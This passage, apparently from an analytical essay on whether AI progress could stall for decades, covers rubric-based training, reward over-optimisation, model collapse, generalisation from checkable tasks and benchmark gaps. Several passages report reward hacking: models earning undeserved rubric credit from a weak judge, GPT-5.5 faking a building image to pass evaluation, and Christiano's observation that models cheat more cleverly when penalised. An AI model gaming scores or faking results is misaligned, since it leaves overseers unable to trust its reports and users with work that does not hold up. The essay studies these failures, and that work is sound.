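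Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions. Compared with the same model trained with simple ratings from 1 to 10, it scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations marked with rubrics written by doctors, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

A further experiment compared training methods on 1,000 medical prompts that were not used in training:

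| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics helped, but they worked better when the model writing them already had a good reference answer, and nobody has one for what the best research agenda of the next decade would be.

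GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, assigned the rewards during training and also scored the main medical comparison. Some of the 31% gain could therefore come from learning to fit answers to GPT-4o-mini's scoring rather than from giving better answers. The gain on the multiple-choice test is smaller but more convincing, because the questions have known answers.

### When the score rises and quality falls

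Reward over-optimisation happens when further training raises a model's score but lowers the true quality of its answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained other reward models on its ratings, trained language models to score well on those reward models, and then used the gold model to score the language models' answers. The gold score rose and then fell.

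They found that the gold score follows a simple curve:

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here *d* measures how far training has moved the model's outputs from where they started (the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence). The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and how much data it learned from. Quality peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), where the slope of the curve is zero. At about 2.7 times that distance, quality is back to its starting level, and beyond that the model is worse than before training.

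Removing the separate reward model does not prevent the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits the results of methods that train a model directly on people's preferences.

Rubric training follows a similar pattern. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) had two judges mark a separate set of answers every 20 training steps. Scores from the judge used in training kept improving, while scores from a stronger, independent judge rose and then fell. The paper's remedy is to leave out randomly selected criteria during training, which makes it harder for the model to succeed with a fixed template.

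Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, investigated whether the judge or the rubric was at fault. They trained small models on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three more capable models then marked the answers again with the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which a model had newly gained credit, and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

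| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new credit was undeserved. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. In about a third of the cases of undeserved credit, the answer had met only part of a criterion with several requirements.

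The stronger judge made far fewer of these mistakes, but it couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. When the panel compared the medical model before and after training, it preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts using the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

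About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something in the answer, and less than 9% was for being correct or avoiding unwanted content. It is easy to list facts that a good answer should contain, but much harder to list every way an answer could mislead.

These experiments are limited because the models were small, the researchers ran each setting only once, and the panel consisted of AI models that might share the training judges' blind spots. Some of the results are also encouraging. In medicine, overall quality fell by 0.95 points with the stronger judge, compared with 2.26 with the weak one. In science it fell by only 0.31.

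Developers can also stop training before quality falls. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign based on the trained model's probabilities, which peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites a study in which mixing checkable and rubric-scored questions worked better than using either alone.

Over-optimisation therefore limits how much a model can learn from an imperfect judge, and a better judge raises that limit. Researchers can ask doctors whether a model's answers to medical questions are really improving. But experts disagree about what makes a good research agenda, so developers training a model to write one might not notice that they had trained it for too long.

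### What model collapse means

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define model collapse as a degenerative process across generations of models. One generation's output pollutes the next one's training data, so later models learn an increasingly distorted picture of reality. They distinguish two stages:

- In early collapse, a model starts to lose information about rare cases, the "tails" of the distribution.
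- In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

The main cause is sampling. If an event appears in one in a million examples, a sample of 100,000 will probably leave it out, and a model trained only on that sample cannot learn about it. Imperfect models and training methods add further errors.

To test this, Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model, OPT-125M, on the previous generation's output. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

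**A bell curve shows how variety disappears.** Suppose a program fits a bell curve to the heights of *n* people. It then draws *n* invented heights from that curve, fits a new curve to those alone, and repeats. The width of each curve depends on its variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

The standard maximum-likelihood estimate measures these distances from the sample's own mean. Because that mean comes from the same points, they lie closer to it on average than to the true mean. The estimate is therefore too low by the expected squared error of the sample mean, which is the true variance divided by *n*:

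expected new variance = old variance × (*n* − 1)/*n*

After *t* generations, the expected variance is ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*t* of its starting value. The last column of this table assumes that the program keeps all its earlier data, including the original measurements. It uses a result from *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026), which proves that the expected loss then never exceeds 2/*n*.

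| Sample size (*n*) | Variance left after 10 generations | After 100 generations | If old data are kept, after any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.003% | At least 80% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | At least 98% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 90% | At least 99.8% |

Correcting the variance estimate by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* keeps the expected variance the same from one generation to the next. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the actual variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1, and *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) reaches the same result. Random rises and falls do not cancel out when they multiply. For example, a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the original amount. A few runs with enormous variance keep the average up while the variance in nearly all the others shrinks.

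### Keeping the original data

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of training successive generations of small language models. Models trained only on the previous generation's stories got steadily worse. When the researchers instead added each generation's stories to all the earlier data, including the original set, the error stayed the same or fell at every model size they tried, from 9 million to 125 million parameters.

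They also proved a version of this result for a simple linear model. If new data replace the old, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, generation *i* adds 1/*i*² as much error as the first, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error.

The remedy worked less well for pictures of faces, where error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared. The language experiments also used tiny models and simple children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, so even the "original" data were synthetic.

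Later work has mostly explored how much real data training needs:

- Turgeman and Tirer studied the case in which developers can't tell real data from generated data and treat them alike. If earlier data are kept and every new batch contains some fixed share of real data, however small, the estimates eventually converge on the truth. But when more than half of each batch is generated, convergence slows down, and it can become extremely slow.
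- *Context Collapse* (2026) found that a refitted bell curve keeps some of its variance if each generation's sample grows fast enough. If a sample of 100 doubles every generation, for example, the expected loss is only about 2% in total, even without any of the original data.
- *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) showed that a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, as long as that other model learns from stable sources.

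Some researchers dispute that keeping old data is enough to prevent model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that it only delays collapse and a finding that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed.

Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, a model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, because any increase in error met their definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same chart that the model had avoided collapse, because the error didn't keep growing. Other papers use the term when extra data help less than they used to.

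Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic versions of model collapse depend on the unrealistic assumption that developers delete their old data after each generation. They consider the loss of rare cases and variety a more realistic danger. Schaeffer also worked on the Gerstgrasser study, so the two papers are not independent, but the point about deletion is sound because developers can keep a copy of their data. By late 2026, including real human data was the standard remedy, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

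### Four failures that people confuse

| Failure | What goes wrong | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Model collapse | Successive models lose rare cases, and later most of the original distribution | Keep the original data and add new human data |
| Loss of variety | A model gives similar answers again and again | Reward different good answers, or use several different models |
| Reward over-optimisation | A model's score rises while true quality falls | Use better judges and rubrics, and stop training earlier |
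| Failure to generalise | Skill at the trained tasks doesn't carry over to others | Train on the other tasks, or find methods that generalise better |

A model can lose variety without training on another generation's output. Suppose it can solve a problem in two good ways, and the checker rewards both equally. If the first happens to appear more often in early samples, training may reinforce it until the second almost disappears. The model would still get the highest score, but a thousand automated researchers who all propose the same experiment would be little more useful than one. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) describes a related worry that people's ideas will narrow across society as AI models train on AI-generated text.

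Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own output, but the checker adds information that the model did not have. In the multiplication example, the model wrote four answers, and the checker identified the only correct one. Training on all four equally would have taught the model nothing about multiplication.

Model collapse is a weak reason to expect a delay of decades. If a new model turned out worse than the last one, its developer could keep using the old model and go back to the old data. A shortage of fresh human text might slow progress, but it wouldn't remove abilities that models already have.

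The case for a long delay depends mainly on models failing to generalise. A model could write correct proofs in many different styles, without collapse or over-optimisation, and still be poor at choosing which theorem to prove. Models do worse on real company research than on benchmarks, which would fit this pattern but could have other causes.

If skill at checkable tasks carries over to tasks that cannot be checked, developers may never need a reliable way to score strategies or research agendas. If it does not, they will have to train models directly on that work, using rubrics and judges that the models can learn to exploit. This over-optimisation would make the failure to generalise much harder to fix.

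## Does skill on checkable tasks carry over?

The argument that a failure to generalise could delay transformative AI by decades has five premises:

1. Training on checkable tasks mainly improves performance on those tasks and on similar ones.
2. Transformative AI also needs skill at work that has no cheap and reliable check.
3. Rubrics, AI judges and other substitutes for a checker do not make up the difference.
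4. AI research itself depends on judgement that is hard to check, so AI systems cannot solve the problem for their developers.
5. Nobody finds a better way to train AI for decades.

Someone could accept the first four and still expect a short delay, because researchers might find a better method within a few years.

Even some people with very short timelines accept much of this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) defends his forecast of superintelligence by 2030 but says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He also says that well-specified coding is a small part of information technology, which he puts at 1% of the economy. AI that mastered only such tasks would struggle to match the impact of the industrial revolution.

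### Where AI does worse than its test scores suggest

In software, the same piece of work can be checked by automatic tests and by a person who decides whether to use it. In METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use without further work. Common problems included poor formatting and too few tests of the new code.

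METR then looked at newer agents in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they reject human work. Unlike human developers, the agents had no chance to revise their code in response to the maintainers' comments.

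Other kinds of office work show a similar gap. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the available credit.

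A score of 65% can overstate how much of the work was usable. A chart with the right data, colours and title but a mislabelled axis might earn most of the marks but be unpublishable. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

Hong and colleagues give three reasons benchmarks can make AI look better at real jobs than it is. Benchmark designers often compare new models with older ones instead of with people, they prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test.

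The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects cost $144,000 in total. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard when the index was launched, and Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% about eight months later.

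The index also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, whose score was almost three times too high for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half times too high for Claude Opus 4.8. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, although its 3D model was flawed. An evaluator could discover this only by inspecting the 3D model in the right software, which current agents do badly. Training an agent with such a judge might teach it to fake more pictures.

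Even so, the AI judge ranked the models in the right order. That makes it somewhat useful for choosing between models, though not for deciding whether a client would pay for their work.

**AI research has both checkable and uncheckable parts.** In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished projects for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A second run of one project, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. Two projects is a very small sample, but the pattern is what the first and fourth premises predict.

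OpenAI's agents have improved quickly on its internal research tasks, but Help Net Security reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful attempts at tasks of four to eight hours. METR concluded that AI at Anthropic can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a post by co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The Indian Express reports that METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

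The gap also appears in programmers' output. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30% (described in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

One explanation is that somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and fit it into a product. A reader of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa describes an extreme case in which half of the work is not coding and nothing can substitute for it. Even infinitely fast coding could then at most double the output. Kwa's post concerns Anthropic's researchers, and others at METR disagree with its assumptions. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of AI's ability, because people have limited time to try new software, however good it is.

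Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, sees a similar division in his own field. In an interview on the website of the investment firm a16z (Li and Litt, 2026), he says that models can grind through calculations and combine known techniques, but still struggle to build theories and identify the right questions.

In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel recalls asking Sanderson, a mathematics educator, three years earlier whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be AGI. Sanderson replied that it would be one more benchmark. He was right, because models have since reached that standard and still cannot do everything else.

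### Evidence that skill does carry over

The gap is also closing quickly on the same freelance index. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports a November lecture by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback. He said AI had gone from under 2% to around 40% in a year on a benchmark of freelance tasks of about ten hours each, apparently the Remote Labor Index. The 40% figure is second-hand, but even the rise to 16% would be hard to explain if training helped only with automatically checked tasks.

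It does not prove that skill at mathematics carried over to architecture. Developers might have trained models directly on design work, using human judges or rubrics to grade it. In that case the first premise could still be true, but the third would be in doubt, because the substitutes for a checker would be working well enough.

Results are much more favourable on **GDPval**, a test of professional work that OpenAI introduced in 2025. It uses tasks from 44 occupations, and experienced professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of these comparisons. Three months later, it reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

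GPT-5.5, a slightly newer model, completed only 6.3% of the freelance projects. Part of the difference is that GDPval tasks come with complete instructions and usually ask for a single document, spreadsheet or presentation, while freelance projects can involve many files and specialised software. So models seem to have learned to write a professional report much sooner than to complete a whole project. OpenAI also designed GDPval and reported its own models' scores.

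Persuasion is another skill without a simple right answer. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results show that AI can beat experts at more than mathematics and code. But persuasion is easier to train for than strategy, because a researcher can measure a donation minutes after a conversation.

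**ARC-AGI-3** tests whether AI can work out unfamiliar games without instructions. The best model scored 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. The harness used for that result, which is the software that connects a model to a test, included features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models fairly.

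Even the lower figure is a very large improvement in six months. It counts against the view that models can only repeat what they saw in training. But a computer scores the games, so success at them is not evidence of good judgement on tasks that have no score.

The same applies to this autumn's mathematics, which impressed many people more than any benchmark did:

| Result | Status | How someone could check it |
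|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, September | Announced by OpenAI; the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding its prize | Expert review or a proof-checking program |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, October | Many include computer-checkable proofs; OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors | The same |
| An Anthropic mathematician's claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, November | Unverified, according to Common Dreams | The same |

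If these results hold up, AI can do original and difficult work on problems that people have already stated precisely. They would be much weaker evidence about whether AI can choose a good problem. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) quotes Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, so the ability may matter less than mathematicians think.

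### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen old ones?

The first premise would be more plausible if reinforcement learning only made a model more reliable at things it could already do. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, its chance of at least one success is

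pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

To illustrate the finding, suppose the original model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems. Training raises its chance of solving one to 90%, but it can no longer solve the other.

| Attempts | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 256 | Almost 100% | 50% |

The trained model is much better with a single attempt, which is what most users care about, but the original solves more problems when both are given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, and concluded that the training had mostly taught models to find answers they could already produce. Learning from a stronger model's answers, by contrast, could add new abilities.

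Two replies dispute this. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, especially when it has hundreds of attempts. When they counted only answers with sound reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts on their main mathematics tests.

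Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that earlier experiments stopped training too soon. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. Afterwards it could solve some logic puzzles that the original model failed no matter how many times it tried. The model improved most on the tasks where it had been weakest.

These experiments used models far smaller than today's best, and the results can change with the length or variety of training. The strict claim that reinforcement learning never adds abilities looks wrong, but most of its benefit may still come from sharpening, particularly in short training runs.

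Tasks that have no checker matter more for a long delay. Suppose a model writes one excellent research agenda in every thousand. If it were writing mathematical proofs, a program could pick out the one correct proof, and training could make such proofs common. Nobody can pick out the best research agenda with similar confidence, so developers wouldn't know how to make the model write excellent ones more often, even though it is able to.

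### What the sceptics still have right

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He repeated this in September 2026, according to the French outlet Alliancy. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that an intelligent machine needs a model of the world that lets it predict the consequences of its actions and plan accordingly. He wants machines to learn much of this from video and other sensory data, as animals do, rather than from text.

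The failures on freelance projects fit this argument fairly well. An agent that can make a convincing picture of a building but not a sound 3D model of it seems to lack some understanding of space. But agents are quickly getting better at working with what they see on a screen. OpenAI reports that Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in about half the time that GPT-5.6 Sol took to complete 65.7%.

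The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks generalise poorly to situations unlike their training data, and that AI should combine them with systems that follow explicit rules. In September he disputed that Astra is AGI. His argument can be adapted to fit this year's successes, since many of the new proofs depend on a rule-based proof checker and coding agents run their programs to find mistakes. A supporter of Marcus could say that AI has advanced fastest where it can use such tools. The gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores also suggests that the software around a model can greatly affect its performance.

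But that argument is about what AI should contain, and developers can give their models any tools. If a language model with a proof checker can do a mathematician's job, it makes little difference to the timeline whether the model could do it alone.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave perhaps the most specific explanation of why training on checkable tasks might not be enough. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, he said AGI was about a decade away because agents could not learn continually from experience, among other weaknesses. He also criticised reinforcement learning for rewarding every step that led to a good result, including the mistakes, whereas a person who solves a hard problem reviews which steps helped. He said that having an AI judge score each step would encourage the model to exploit the judge's errors.

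Computer use has improved a lot in the year since then, which weakens Karpathy's case in some ways, but the complaint about learning still stands. An employee who spends six months at a company learns its customers, its software and the manager's preferences, mostly without anyone scoring each decision. Current AI systems can read notes from earlier work, but Patel says they still lack the basic learning abilities that would make them productive in most jobs. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't replace his video editor.

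Neither LeCun nor Karpathy has predicted a delay of decades. LeCun wrote in 2024 that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, and Karpathy's estimate works out to about 2035. Both think something important is missing but expect researchers to find it reasonably soon. Accepting the fifth premise therefore requires more pessimism than two of the best-known sceptics have shown.

### Will AI research follow mathematics?

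Christiano and Patel argue directly against the fourth premise. They accept that AI has improved unevenly, but think it is improving at AI research, which matters most because an AI that could automate it could then find what AI still lacks in other fields.

In the second of his three lectures, Christiano said that AI produced more progress in mathematics in October than there had been in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he thinks machine learning could make similar gains. He acknowledges that the field is "messier" than mathematics and depends more on compute, but it also attracts more attention and investment because automating AI research is a major goal for the leading companies.

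Infobae reports that Christiano raised his probability of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds within two months, though he has little confidence in the data behind it. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview recorded around the same time, he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. Even this forecast, one of the most alarming, would leave about a two-in-three chance that superintelligence takes longer than a year.

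Patel's argument has four main steps:

1. AI is already very good at well-specified problems that reward persistence and knowledge of many fields.
2. Mathematicians value new concepts, but AI companies mostly want methods that work. Trying thousands of plausible ideas is therefore more useful in AI research than in mathematics.
3. Researchers can measure whether an idea works. For example, they can test how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training.
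4. Better learning methods help in many areas at once. The transformer was designed for translation, and the first reasoning models trained on mathematics and simple coding, but both turned out to be useful for much else.

He supports the second step with the history of the transformer. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier, because researchers already knew the main ideas and needed to combine them. If many advances are like this, an AI could find them by tirelessly trying combinations, even without unusually good taste.

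Patel also cites a study he worked on with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They compared the data and model designs available between 2019 and 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and synthetic data. Machine-learning researchers can make these improvements without being experts in the subject of the data, so automated researchers might be able to make them too.

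A reader, Cindy Wu, objects that the hard part is deciding what to measure, because much of the work of building AGI is turning a vague goal, such as good judgement, into a score that a model can't exploit. Patel answers that researchers can use general measures of intelligence, such as how quickly an AI masters a new video game, or whether an AI trained only on pre-1700 texts could discover general relativity.

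That answer deals with part of the objection. Such measures are much harder to satisfy with superficial tricks than a rubric is, and an AI that learned new games as quickly as a person might also learn a new job quickly. But nobody knows how well skill on these measures carries over to other work, and a model could become excellent at predicting text and playing games and still be a poor strategist. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that in six months the best models had gone from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. But that improvement came from new models, not from one model learning quickly by itself.

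Small experiments can also mislead researchers, because an idea that improves a small model may fail in a large one. Human researchers use judgement to decide which few ideas to test at full size. Automated researchers could make up for worse judgement by running more full-size tests, but only with enough chips, so a shortage of compute would make the fourth premise more plausible.

Christiano also worries about researchers relying on scores. The introduction to a written version of his lectures says that training produces models that increasingly cheat to get high scores, and sometimes cheat more cleverly when developers penalise them for it. He thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models. Cheating would be a serious danger if the models were powerful, but it might also slow automated research. If agents often faked their results, people would have to check far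 more of their work.

Christiano and Patel make a strong case that AI research is easier to automate than most other hard-to-check work. The case that automated researchers would quickly close every other gap in AI's abilities is weaker, because it depends on new methods generalising as widely as the transformer did.

### How long the gap would have to last

A gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on real work delays transformative AI by decades only if the gap lasts for decades. The size of the gap today matters much less than how quickly AI is improving at real work. The figures in this section are arithmetic, not forecasts.

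Naam found a 33- to 41-fold gap between the benchmark and real research tasks, which is a little over five doublings. If performance on real work doubled every four months, as it does on the benchmark, it would be less than two years behind. A 20-year lag at that pace would require a gap of 60 doublings, or a factor of about a billion billion.

The delay would be much longer if AI improved more slowly at real work than on the benchmark. Going from Naam's figure of 16 minutes at OpenAI to tasks that take a person a full working year would require about 13 doublings. At the benchmark's current pace of four months each, they would take a little over four years. They would last until the end of 2047 only if each took about 19 months, nearly five times as long.

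Existing data don't suggest anything that slow. OpenAI's success rate on two- to four-hour research tasks doubled in seven months. The freelance index has risen even faster. At its launch score of 2.5%, agents had one success for every 39 failures. When Fable 5 reached 16.1%, the ratio was about one to five, and at Christiano's figure of 40% it is two to three. These odds have doubled roughly every three months. If that continued, agents would complete 90% of the projects by about autumn 2027. For agents to reach 90% only in 2047, the odds would have to double every five or six years instead.

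This trend may not continue, because the last projects could be much harder than the first. Completing a commission also doesn't require deciding which commission is worth paying for. Kan, Megalaa and Dylan Patel (2026) found in *GDPx* that the best model scored only 12% on their new test of valuable work in fields such as chip design, finance and AI research. They wanted a test at the limit of what models can do, so a low first score is not surprising, and the first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were even lower.

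**The case for a delay of decades is strongest for tasks with the slowest feedback.** Patel's conversation with Sanderson covers how long mathematicians can take to recognise an important new concept, sometimes a century. No benchmark tracks progress in that kind of judgement. If an AI could learn business strategy only from the results of its own strategies, and each took three years to show results, it would get at most six rounds of feedback in 20 years.

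Human strategists also get to see the results of only a few major decisions. They learn from other people's experience, from history and from quick feedback on smaller decisions, and AI can use all of these too. Copies of one system could also advise a thousand companies at once and share what they learned. A delay of decades therefore requires AI to remain much worse than people at learning from limited experience.

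AI might also transform the economy while people still supplied the judgement. If AI did 90% of the work and people did the rest at their usual speed, output could rise up to tenfold before human work limited it. That would probably be enough to count as transformative. If people still had to do half the work, output could only double. So the second premise depends on how much of the economy's work turns out to resist automation.

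The remaining uncertainty is mostly about new methods. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a major new method appears at random about once every five years, roughly as often as deep learning's breakthrough in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024 would suggest. The chance that a 20-year period contains no method that closes the gap depends heavily on how likely each one is to do so:

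| Chance that a new method closes the gap | Chance that none does in 20 years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 67% |
| 20% | 45% |
| 50% | 14% |

Someone who thinks each new method has only a small chance of closing the gap can reasonably expect a long delay. But major methods may arrive more often now, because far more people work on AI than in 2012, and they have vastly more compute and AI systems to help them. If methods arrived twice as often and each had a 20% chance of closing the gap, there would be only a 20% chance that none did so in 20 years.

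Forecasters who take the gap seriously still tend to expect it to close sooner than that. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told Patel that he expects AI to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031 and to beat all humans at learning and doing any job around 2033. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, 13 years after a 2027 baseline. For the gap to cause a delay of decades, meaning at least 20 years, it would have to last at least seven years longer than he expects.

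## How the scenarios interact, and how likely a delay of decades is

Each of the three scenarios requires five things to go wrong, and problems in one scenario can make the others more or less likely. Some of these interactions would lengthen a delay, and others would shorten it.

### How one scenario could make another worse

If AI stops getting better at the work customers most need, a shortage of money could keep developers from fixing the problem:

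1. Customers find that higher benchmark scores don't make AI more useful to them, so they stop increasing what they spend.
2. AI developers miss their revenue targets, and investors and lenders demand better terms or leave.
3. Developers have less compute for experiments.
4. They take longer to find a training method that works on tasks without a checker.

There are a few hints of the first two steps. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* lists low returns for businesses and the lack of a surge in new products among its signs of a bubble. In an interview summarised in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Patel and Christiano discuss why revenue growth is slowing when METR says AI progress has doubled. But percentage growth usually slows as a company gets larger, and the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and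 Intel* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter and was profitable for the second consecutive quarter.

Regulation can also make funding scarcer. Banks paused a major loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre days after the United States began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries, according to Investing News Network (2026). Slow permits have a similar effect because lenders expect interest while a project waits. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, chips that sit unused for a year lose about a third of their value.

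A crash could in turn weaken the industry politically. Troise reports in *How the Midterms Shook Up Wall Street* that Elon Musk spent more than $445 million to help Republicans in the midterms. Much of his fortune is in shares of his own companies, so a crash could leave him with less to spend. Supporters of AI argue that data centres keep the American economy growing, which would be harder to claim after a bust. But politicians might hesitate to put new burdens on an industry that was already laying people off.

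### What the market reactions show

Investors had two chances in the autumn to react to the prospect of slower AI development. The first was Amodei's essay, published on Saturday 12 September. An index of chip shares fell 6% the following Monday, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at Swissquote, asked who would pay for the infrastructure if the AI race slowed, since the leases and debts would remain.

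Chip shares recovered within about a week, helped by the success of a new AI assistant from Meta. Amodei had not withdrawn his proposal, so investors apparently decided it wouldn't reduce spending much. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times that he expected no significant slowdown. Other analysts pointed out that companies could keep selling access to their current models during a pause.

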